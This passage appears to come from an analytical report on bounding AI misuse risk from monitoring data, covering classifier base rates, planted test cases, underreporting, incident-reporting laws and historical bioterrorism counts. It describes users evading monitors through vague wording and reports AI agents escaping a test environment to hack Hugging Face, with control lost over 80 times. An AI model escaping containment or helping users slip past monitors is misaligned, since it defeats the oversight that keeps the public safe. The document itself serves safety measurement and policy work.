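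For hacking, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that it found no malicious activity at all on Fable or Mythos. Criminals have an obvious use for a model that is good at finding software flaws, so if large numbers of them had been able to exploit Fable easily, some would probably have come to light within nine weeks. Finding none is decent evidence that the model and its safeguards together were hard to abuse on a large scale, but poor evidence about the model alone, which is what a developer releases when it publishes the weights.

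A developer considering such a release would learn more from the requests its safeguards blocked. A blocked request from a capable group, like the one that began the chikungunya case, shows that the group exists and wants help. After release, the safeguards would no longer stop the group from getting that help.

### A hundred dangerous accounts in a billion

A provider looks for dangerous users by running classifiers over its traffic and having people read what the classifiers flag. This can fail for a very rare kind of user even when the classifiers are very accurate.

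Suppose a service has one billion accounts, 100 of which belong to people working on a weapon, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the dangerous accounts and 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag 90 dangerous accounts and about one million harmless ones, so about one flag in 11,000 is correct. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each flagged account, reviewing them all would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

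The general formula follows from Bayes' rule:

share of flags that are correct = (p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

p is the share of accounts that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous accounts that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. When p is far smaller than f, the share of flags that are correct is close to p × s / f, so halving f roughly doubles it.

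A provider can make the classifier stricter about what it flags, but it will then miss more dangerous accounts. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off:

| Dangerous accounts flagged | False alarm rate | Harmless accounts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1 in 34 |

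The number of people available to read the flags can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. If analysts can review only 1,000 of the million flags in the first row and choose them at random, they will find 0.09 dangerous accounts on average and have a 91 percent chance of finding none. Although the classifier catches 90 percent of dangerous accounts, the whole system's detection probability is 0.09 percent. Ranking the flags by severity would help, but capable attackers may deliberately make their requests look less alarming than a student's blunt question.

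The total number of flags is also almost useless for measuring the danger. If the number of dangerous accounts rose from 100 to 1,000, the classifier would flag 810 more of them. But a count of about one million false alarms varies by about 1,000 from one period to the next by chance alone, so the provider could not tell the tenfold rise from random variation.

#### Suicidal planning as a comparison

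OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem when it estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives a total of more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, respectively.

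Suicidal planning, at 0.15 percent, is 15,000 times as common as the weapons work in the example, though OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare. If the same imaginary classifier were used to detect suicidal planning among a billion accounts, it would correctly flag 1.35 million people and wrongly flag about one million. More than half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 11,000 for the weapons work.

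Even at this prevalence, false alarms can distort an estimate. If 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, the same classifier would flag 0.16 percent of all users, more than twice the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures can change the reported numbers significantly. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Human review leaves uncertainty too, since clinicians who rated whether the model's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Deciding whether a virologist is secretly working on a weapon is surely harder than rating those responses.

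#### Searching a smaller group

The best way to reduce the base-rate problem is to search where dangerous users are more common. If investigators could pick out 10,000 accounts that contain 50 of the 100 dangerous ones, the same classifier would flag 45 dangerous accounts and only about ten harmless ones. Anthropic took this approach in its 30-day search, which covered only activity associated with certain state institutions.

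But investigators then find only the kind of person they were looking for. The search excludes the other 50 dangerous accounts in the example, however accurate the classifier is. A search of state institutions would miss a small extremist group or a lone scientist with no suspicious affiliation, so it cannot give an upper bound on misuse by such people.

A second check on every flag would also reduce false alarms, but by less if it tends to repeat the first classifier's mistakes. If the two made errors independently, a second check of the same quality would leave 81 dangerous accounts and only 1,000 harmless ones. But the first classifier's false alarms are likely to be mostly biologists, and a second check may flag them for the same reasons. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of these harmless accounts again, 200,000 would remain.

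Classifiers that block requests are even less suitable for counting dangerous users. At launch, Fable's safeguards switched to a weaker model in just under 5 percent of sessions, mostly because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin. That rate is tolerable when a mistake only gives someone a less capable answer, but a provider could not investigate every switch.

### Precursors as substitute endpoints

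When a developer counts precursors, such as suspicious research efforts, instead of attacks, it is using what medical researchers call a "surrogate", or substitute, endpoint. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug, for example, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes.

Providers can detect a rise in research efforts sooner than a rise in attempts. If a provider normally found 35 research efforts a month by the same method, a doubling would almost certainly stand out within one month. Detecting a doubling in attempts that happen once a year could take a decade, according to the earlier calculations.

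It is hard to estimate how often these efforts would lead to an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 35 new efforts appeared every month, or 420 a year. If one in 1,000 led to an attack, there would be an attack every 2.4 years on average, compared with every 238 years if one in 100,000 did. The provider can count the efforts quite precisely and still have no idea which fraction is closer to the truth.

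A precursor can still be useful without a known ratio if it reliably rises and falls with the risk. But an intervention can reduce a precursor while increasing the risk, as has happened in medicine. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

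Blocking dangerous requests on a hosted model could have a similar effect on the evidence. It reduces the number of suspicious research efforts in that model's logs and may also lower the real risk. But if the users move to another provider, the risk remains the same despite the drop, and a developer that published the weights because of that drop would make matters worse.

Changes to the monitoring can mislead in the same way. In Anthropic's tests, Fable handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85 percent less often after the August classifier update. Anyone using those handovers as a precursor of misuse would have seen a large apparent improvement, though only the classifier had changed. To compare one month with another, a developer needs to keep an unchanged version of its classifier running in the background or rerun the new one over old conversations.

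Users also learn what attracts attention. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in the progress reports vague. Later documents in the chikungunya case stressed the loss of biological functions, rather than the gain, when describing changes to the virus. A precursor that depends on how people describe their work will become less reliable as they learn to describe it differently.

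Signs that appear only in a longer pattern of use are harder to disguise but harder to detect. Anthropic's report also describes someone who used Claude to buy equipment for Russian customers, including defence companies. Each request for a price or a list of suppliers looked ordinary, and the purpose emerged only from the whole series. OpenAI is developing ways for ChatGPT to recognise risks that become clear only over time. The work so far covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology.

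Some dangerous projects may produce no precursor. An experienced virologist might need a model for only one difficult step, so a long suspicious effort is more typical of people who need a lot of help. A single customer got a full orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. At the opposite extreme, the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic measured peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

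A low or falling count of detected misuse is reassuring only if the developer can show that its monitoring would have caught the attempts that worry it.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

Anthropic carried out one large search of a known number of conversations after discovering a gap in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological and chemical classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging that would have flagged dangerous exchanges for review. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges on these platforms in that time.

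Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers posed as attackers. Staff read all 62 of the others, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations and no clearly concerning misuse.

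The search was manageable because Anthropic already knew where 95 percent of the flags came from. A public service cannot set aside most of its flags so easily. Even with 133 million exchanges, finding nobody among 50,000 contractors is weak evidence about a billion people. If only 100 people in a billion are dangerous, a random group of 50,000 has a 99.5 percent chance of containing none of them. The contractors were not a random group, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied them.

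It also doesn't show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, since staff read only the ones it had flagged. Anthropic could estimate the detection probability from its testers' transcripts if it knows how many conversations they held on dangerous biology. It would divide the number flagged by that total. The Next Web gives the number flagged but not the total.

A developer can make this comparison on purpose by planting test cases. Airports already do so. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage, and supervisors record how many the screeners notice. For a hosted model, it might work as follows:

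1. Specialists write realistic scenarios, including some that unfold over weeks, avoid alarming words or use several accounts.
2. Testers play them out through ordinary accounts, without telling the analysts who review flags.
3. The developer records how many the classifier flags, how many an analyst reads, and how many the analyst recognises as serious.
4. It divides the last number by the number planted, which gives the detection probability for cases of this kind.

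Testing the whole process matters because losses compound across stages. Suppose the provider retains 80 percent of the relevant traffic, the classifier flags 90 percent of the dangerous cases in it, and analysts recognise 60 percent of those. The system then catches only 43 percent of the dangerous cases, but a developer that published just the classifier's score would report 90 percent.

If analysts recognised 22 of 50 planted cases, the estimated detection probability would be 44 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 59 percent. Six months with no real cases would ordinarily give an upper bound of 6 a year. Dividing by 0.44 raises it to about 14, and a cautious developer would divide by 0.30 and get 20. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of cases takes about 300 planted cases without a miss, by the same rule of three that gives the bound of 6 a year. The developer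 can produce these test cases whenever it likes, which it can't do with real attacks.

Planted cases are also useful for exposing simple failures. With a single one on the contractor platforms, Anthropic could have learned within days, instead of after eleven months, that nobody was receiving any flags. The company wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." Providers could look for such issues with few resources by regularly running planted tests on every route into a model.

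Testing a model's resistance to attack does not replace monitoring its traffic. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for finding a jailbreak that would defeat the model's safeguards across the board, and more than 1,000 hours of work produced none. The testing measured how well the safeguards block requests, but not whether anyone would notice a user who got past them.

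The main weakness of planted cases is that testers can only imitate attackers they can imagine. If they write crude scenarios, the monitor will look better than it is. Realistic scenarios require weapons experts, who may have to handle dangerous information to write them. The developer should report results separately for novices, skilled scientists and well-funded groups, since an average could hide a complete failure to detect the most dangerous users. Planted cases also cannot measure how many people avoid the service, or how many plots are discovered only through the police.

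## How many incidents go unreported

Planted test cases can show how much one provider's monitoring misses. Anyone who judges a model by the public record misses more, because several other people or organizations have to pass a case on before it becomes public.

Suppose a man spends months asking a hosted model how to grow a dangerous bacterium in a rented garage, then gives up because his cultures keep dying. His attempt could drop out of the record at five points:

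1. Nobody notices. The provider's classifiers never flag his account, and he throws the equipment away.
2. Someone notices but does not connect the attempt to AI. His landlord finds the equipment and calls the police, who never look at his chat history.
3. The provider notices and keeps it private. It bans the account and publishes nothing.
4. A government classifies the case, to protect its sources or to keep details of the method secret.
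5. The case becomes public, but nobody enters it in a database. A local newspaper covers the trial, and no database editor sees the article.

The detection probability therefore depends on who is counting, and a claim of "no known incidents" means little unless we know which incidents its source could have learned about. A developer that banned the man knows about him even if the public never does, but may not hear about someone the police caught without its help. A journalist, a regulator or a rival developer may know only about cases that got past all five points.

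### What the incident databases count

The best-known public list is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that accepts public submissions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that the database collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses between its launch in November 2020 and October 2025, including 279 since the start of 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find news articles about AI harms and group those about the same event. It also covers hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm but did not.

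Neither count can be turned into a rate. Both depend on what journalists choose to cover, and Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents attention-grabbing cases. If newspapers covered 10 percent of incidents instead of 5 percent, the count would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same. One entry may also combine many separate events. There is also no matching figure for exposure, because outsiders generally cannot tell which model was behind a harmful system, let alone how many people were using it.

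Because news coverage favours dramatic stories, a foiled biological plot involving a chatbot would probably reach the databases if journalists learned of it. Most incidents of this kind that are missing from the databases are ones journalists never heard about.

### Legal duties to report

A legal duty to report incidents could bring out cases that providers would otherwise keep private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions with such a duty for general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The table compares three of these regimes. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act.

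| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or tampers with weights, or after loss of control of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
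| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Critical safety incidents", the term California also uses | 72 hours | The state government |

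The first item in the California row matters most for misuse. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. On an ordinary reading, the man in the garage would not trigger a report, even if the provider knew everything about him, because he harmed nobody. The EU's threshold is much lower, at a single death, but it also generally requires harm to have occurred. Reports under these laws will therefore capture disasters much better than failed attempts, which an observation window would have to count.

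The California deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so the law does not shorten the time before discovery. The reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must produce an anonymised annual summary. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027, with none filed so far, so there is no official count yet. If that summary contains no misuse incidents, it will mean that no developer discovered and reported harm above the threshold, but there could still have been dozens of failed attempts.

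#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. These laws may not have required anyone to report it. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it far from clear whether the California, New York or Illinois law required a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

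In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News. California sued the company in November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If OpenAI had made public only the Hugging Face breach and the six September cases out of those 80, outsiders would have known about fewer than one in ten. The comparison is rough, because the company and the state may define an incident differently, and these were failures of control rather than misuse, but it is rare evidence of the gap between what a provider knows and what it publishes.

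The lawsuit may also affect what other companies disclose. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries seldom work well when they are used both to learn from incidents and to punish them, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to report. A developer could conclude from the case that it is safer not to compile a list of its incidents. But California is suing partly over what OpenAI withheld, so a developer could also conclude that it is safer to disclose them.

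In November 2026 California's government recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The value of a wider reporting duty for an observation window depends mainly on whether it would cover serious attempts that fail.

### Side effects that doctors do not report

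Nobody has measured what share of AI misuse goes unreported. The best-measured comparison comes from medicine, where doctors in most countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to an official system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, and the data could be used to calculate how many of the cases they found had never reached the official system.

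The median study found that 94 percent had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. One might expect doctors to be more careful about serious side effects, but the evidence for this is mixed:

| Type of side effect | Median share unreported |
|---|---|
| All, across 37 studies | 94% |
| All, in five studies of general practice | 95% |
| Serious or severe, in the same five studies | 80% |
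| Serious or severe, in five hospital studies | 95% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs, in 19 studies | 85% |

These figures correspond to detection probabilities of 5 to 20 percent. They come from systems in which the person reporting had usually done nothing wrong and had little to lose. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cite an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals knew and believed about it.

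The 94 percent figure may be far too high or too low for AI misuse, depending on the event. A mass-casualty attack would almost certainly reach the public record in some form, but investigators might not find out that the attacker had used a model, or which one. They might also mistake a biological attack for a natural outbreak, at least at first.

A failed or abandoned attempt to build a weapon may be less visible than a drug reaction. Unlike a patient with a bad rash, who wants a doctor to see it, someone building a weapon tries to hide the work and may leave nothing to find if they give up. Researchers could measure under-reporting in medicine by looking for every case in a hospital, but they have no equivalent way to search the world for abandoned weapons projects. The share of such attempts that is reported might be even lower than 6 percent.

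### Correcting the upper bound

Let q be the detection probability. If attempts happen at a certain rate and each has the same independent chance q of being detected, then detected attempts happen at q times that rate. A window with none puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of *detected* attempts, where n is the exposure. Dividing by q gives the bound on all attempts:

upper bound = 3 / (q × n)

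If the probability of detecting an attempt, q, is 0.2, six months with no detected attempts gives an upper bound of 30 attempts a year, compared with 6 if every attempt were detected. A q of 0.2 matches the highest of the medical figures, which is for serious side effects in general practice.

| Share of attempts detected | Bound after 6 quiet months | Bound after 12 quiet months | Quiet time needed for a bound of 6 a year |
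|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 a year | 3 a year | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 1 year |
| 20% | 30 | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 6% | 100 | 50 | 8.3 years |
| 1% | 600 | 300 | 50 years |

Improving detection has the same effect on the bound as waiting longer. Raising the detection rate q from 0.2 to 0.4 over a six-month window changes the bound as much as hosting the model for six more months at q = 0.2. A developer that wants to release soon would probably prefer to improve detection.

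Underreporting also lowers statistical power. If there is one attempt a year, a six-month window has a 39 percent chance of catching at least one with perfect detection, but only about 10 percent when q is 0.2. At that q, six months with no detected attempts would be hardly any evidence against the higher rate. Someone who began by giving even odds to one attempt a year and one a century would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 48 percent, compared with 38 percent under perfect detection.

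Poor detection doesn't weaken a positive finding in the same way. With q at 0.2, exactly one detected attempt in six months is about 91 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, compared with 61 times under perfect detection. The ratio is higher because other attempts may have gone undetected. This assumes that the detected attempt was not a false alarm.

#### When nobody knows the detection probability

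Using an average can badly mislead a developer that is unsure about q. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: its monitoring works and catches 50 percent of attempts, or it has a hidden flaw and catches 2 percent. The average is 26 percent, which gives an upper bound of 23 attempts a year after six months with none detected. But a flawed monitor could easily detect nothing even if attempts were much more frequent. If the developer instead calculates the chance of detecting nothing under each possibility, averages the two chances, and finds the rate at which that average is 5 percent, the bound is about 230 a year, ten times as high.

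The same problem arises when detection rates differ between kinds of attacker. If a monitor catches half of attempts by novices but only 2 percent of those by trained scientists, six months without a detection give an upper bound of 12 attempts a year by novices and 300 by scientists, who are more likely to succeed.

Because of the surfacing delay, q also has to mean the chance of detection by the day of the decision.

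### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists use it with lists of patients instead of catches of fish.

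For AI misuse, one list might come from a provider and the other from the police. Suppose the provider knows of 20 serious attempts and the police know of 15, with five on both lists. The provider's list contains five of the 15 police cases, so it seems to catch about a third of all attempts. If 20 is a third of the total, there were about 60. In general:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

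The two lists contain 30 different cases, so about 30 more are missing from both, for a total of about 60. This estimate is rough because only five cases appear on both lists. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total to 55, with a 95 percent interval from about 30, the number of known cases, to 83.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. That is unlikely to hold for misuse, because clumsy people are easier for everyone to catch. Suppose there were 100 attempts, 40 by clumsy people and 60 by careful ones, and that the provider and the police each independently caught half of the clumsy ones and 5 percent of the careful ones. Each list would have about 23 cases, with about ten on both, and the formula would give a total of 52, missing nearly half the attempts, almost all of them by careful people.

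Referrals cause the same error, because a provider that reports its cases to the police increases the overlap and makes both lists look more complete than they are. Bans can make the estimate too high, because the overlap shrinks if a banned user gives up before the police could have noticed anything. Someone who works with downloaded weights and never attracts police attention cannot appear on either list, so comparing the lists cannot reveal them.

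Capture-recapture also gives no estimate for a period in which nobody saw any incidents, because with two empty lists the formula divides zero by zero. It could still be useful for a more common precursor, such as sustained suspicious research efforts, where two independent teams or two different classifiers might each find dozens. The formula would then estimate how many such efforts both had missed, though the estimate would probably still be too low.

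### Pooling reports across providers

Someone planning an attack may use several AI services, so providers could improve their chance of detecting an attempt by combining their records. If an attacker uses three services and each has an independent 20 percent chance of recognising the attempt, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent. The bound after six quiet months would then fall from 30 attempts a year to about 12. Pooling could also reveal attempts that look suspicious only in the combined records. It doesn't add calendar time, however, so five providers with six quiet months each still have only six months of evidence about attempts worldwide.

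Providers would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write down, before launch, why they believe a model does not threaten national security. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice grow a pathogen, a novice's making real progress with the model's help would count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt.

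Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or broad reporting duties may discourage people from reporting or overwhelm the agency with poor reports. They recommend starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. That may be sensible for AI harms in general, but it would be a mistake to leave serious failed attempts at catastrophic misuse to voluntary reporting, since the medical evidence shows how few cases voluntary systems can capture.

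Someone would also have to work out which reports describe the same case. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by California's governor in September, refers to "multiple instances of apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons." That phrase doesn't show how many instances there were, or whether any are among the five cases Anthropic published. Anonymised summaries like the one due in California have the same drawback. Matching cases requires details such as dates, payment records or the agent involved, which raise privacy and security problems. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about misuse may carry risks.

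One solution is to send the details to a body that companies trust and that can keep them secret. US aviation has had such an arrangement for decades. Pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which can guarantee their anonymity, rather than to the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. For AI, the White House recommended an information-sharing centre in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but Gailmard and colleagues point out that the centre is meant for sharing information about security threats and falls short of a full reporting system.

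A pooled record would also have to include providers that found nothing, and how thoroughly they searched. If three companies report no attempts and two send no report, the body collecting the reports needs to know whether those two searched at all. It would also need each provider's dates covered, models and safeguards in use, share of traffic retained and results from any planted tests. Without these, it could count reported incidents but not estimate q, so it could not say how many attempts a period with no reports had ruled out.

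## How often weapons attempts occur and how late they surface

Researchers have compiled lists of past biological and chemical attacks and plots, which give a rough base rate for the years before capable AI models existed. The cases with known dates also show how long an attempt can stay hidden, and therefore how much of it a short observation period could reveal.

### Counting past attempts

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998) is the most detailed public list of cases involving biological agents, and it covers the whole twentieth century. Carus searched open sources for cases in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. The 2001 revision lists 269 alleged cases. Carus could confirm 180 of them, but 137 of those were only threats or hoaxes.

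Terrorist groups account for 27 of the confirmed cases. Thirteen of these were threats or hoaxes, and six went no further than interest. In the other eight, the group apparently obtained an agent. Five of the eight used it or tried to, and only one, the Rajneeshee cult, is known to have harmed anybody. Its members poisoned restaurant salad bars in Oregon in 1984. About 751 people fell ill and none died. The other four were the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, Polish resistance fighters in the Second World War, Kenyan insurgents whom the British blamed for poisoning cattle, and a British protest group that dumped contaminated soil at a research centre to make a political point.

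The 27 cases average about one every four years. Cases in which a weapon was used average one every 20 years, and one case in a century caused illness.

These figures suggest how often interest in such weapons leads to harm, which a developer would need to know to interpret precursors, but they cover very few cases. Eight acquisitions without a mass-casualty attack are still compatible with a success rate of up to 31 percent per acquisition. Records of the early stages are probably also the least complete.

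Newer lists use other definitions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment with 42 bioterrorism incidents and 24 biocrimes, many of them hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents, based on the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of attacks since 1970. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, refers to six commonly identified incidents. Chemical attacks are more frequent. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353, with 44 deaths.

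| Event | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed biological case, including hoaxes (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Confirmed use of a biological agent by anyone (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Confirmed use by a terrorist group (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Bioterrorism incident (2015 assessment) | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Biocrime (2015 assessment) | 1990–2015 | 24 | 0.9 |
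| Terrorist attack with a biological agent (Global Terrorism Database) | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Chemical terrorism incident | 1970–2021 | 353 | 6.8 |

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that other estimates for biological incidents range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. The chance of six months without an incident is 84 percent at the low end and 17 percent at the high end. Six months without one could therefore be routine or mildly surprising, depending on what the researchers counted.

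Annual counts also vary widely around the average. Chemical incidents reached 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. A developer that launched a model in 2016 might have attributed the drop to its own safeguards.

The record of past cases also changes as researchers look harder. Carus initially thought that only three of 12 known terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, but by 2001 the figure was 19 of 27. Carus sees this as a sign of growing interest, which is plausible, but nobody had tried to list bioterrorism incidents systematically from unclassified sources until 1995, so some of the rise may just reflect better searching.

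Mass casualties are very rare in all these lists. The only fatal incident among the 42 in the 2015 assessment is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Carus found no confirmed terrorist attack with a biological agent that killed anyone between 1900 and 2000. By the rule of three, a century without an attack that killed 100 people puts the upper bound on the rate of such attacks at one in 34 years. A Polish official claimed that the wartime resistance killed 200 Germans with biological agents. If that unconfirmed claim were true, the bound would be one in 21 years. Either way, a hundred years of history cannot rule out a rate far above the limit of one in 1,000 years used earlier.

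### When the largest attacks dominate

A count treats an attack that kills one person the same as one that kills thousands. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, looked at size instead. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks of all kinds between 1968 and 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Among these severe attacks, the frequency of each size falls roughly as a power law with an exponent of 2.4. Adding up all sizes above x lowers the exponent by one, which gives:

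share of severe attacks that kill at least x people = (x / 10)^(−1.4)

Under this rule, attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. The attacks in New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people by the count Clauset and Woodard use, and the formula implies that 0.0385 percent of attacks are at least that deadly. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks, or a 32 percent chance of at least one in the 40 years. Clauset and Woodard also tried other curves that fitted about as well and allowed for uncertainty in the fit, which gave a range of 11 to 35 percent. An attack of this size was therefore not especially improbable, even though it was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest in the data.

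The same curve implies that attacks killing at least 1,000 people make up only 0.16 percent of severe attacks but about 16 percent of the expected deaths from severe attacks. For international attacks, the fitted exponent is 1.9. When the exponent is below 2, the average number of deaths per attack keeps growing as one allows for larger possible attacks, so a record of small attacks may leave out most of the expected harm.

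For chemical and biological weapons alone, Clauset and Woodard estimate a 2.3 percent chance of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 8.5 percent. Their estimate for explosives is 37 percent. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but they have been rare at every size.

An AI model could make severe attacks more common without changing the total number of attacks. If the exponent fell from 2.4 to 2.2, attacks the size of 11 September would become about three times as frequent. Estimating the exponent precisely enough to tell those two values apart takes about 200 severe attacks, and there are none involving biological weapons. A developer that counted every attempt for six months would still learn almost nothing about such a change.

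Researchers disagree about whether small attacks are a guide to large ones. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) describes a problem with using large-scale historical trends alone to predict rare events. Clauset and Woodard reply in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the pattern is regular enough to estimate the frequency of large attacks accurately from that of much less severe ones. Their argument seems reasonable for bombs and guns, which caused most of the deaths in their data. It is weaker for a contagious disease, because an outbreak can keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

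### Four programmes, from start to recognition

The surfacing delay has varied from weeks to decades:

| Case | Start | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee poisonings | 29 August 1984 | 16 September 1985, when the cult's leader accused former aides | 1 year |
| Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release | Late June 1993 | After the police raids of March 1995 | At least 21 months |
| US anthrax letters | 18 September 2001 (first postmarks) | First half of October 2001 | 2 to 4 weeks |
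| Soviet Biopreparat programme | 1973 | October 1989 by Western intelligence; 1992 by public admission | 16 to 19 years |

Health officials investigated the 1984 Oregon outbreak at once but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Investigators found the matching strain in the commune's laboratory only in October 1985, after the cult had split. According to Carus, the first official account of the attack appeared in 1997. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) treats the case as evidence that even a small group with limited resources can threaten the wider public.

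Aum Shinrikyo's members sprayed anthrax from the roof of the cult's building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Police began to uncover the biological programme only after the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. As late as February 2001, Carus wrote that there was no evidence the cult had produced any pathogen. In December 2001, American and Japanese researchers reported that a sample officials had collected outside the building in 1993 contained a harmless strain of anthrax.

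The anthrax attack was discovered quickly because the sender wanted it noticed and put threatening notes in the letters. Doctors diagnosed the first victim on 4 October 2001, but the FBI did not name its suspect, a government scientist who had just died, until August 2008.

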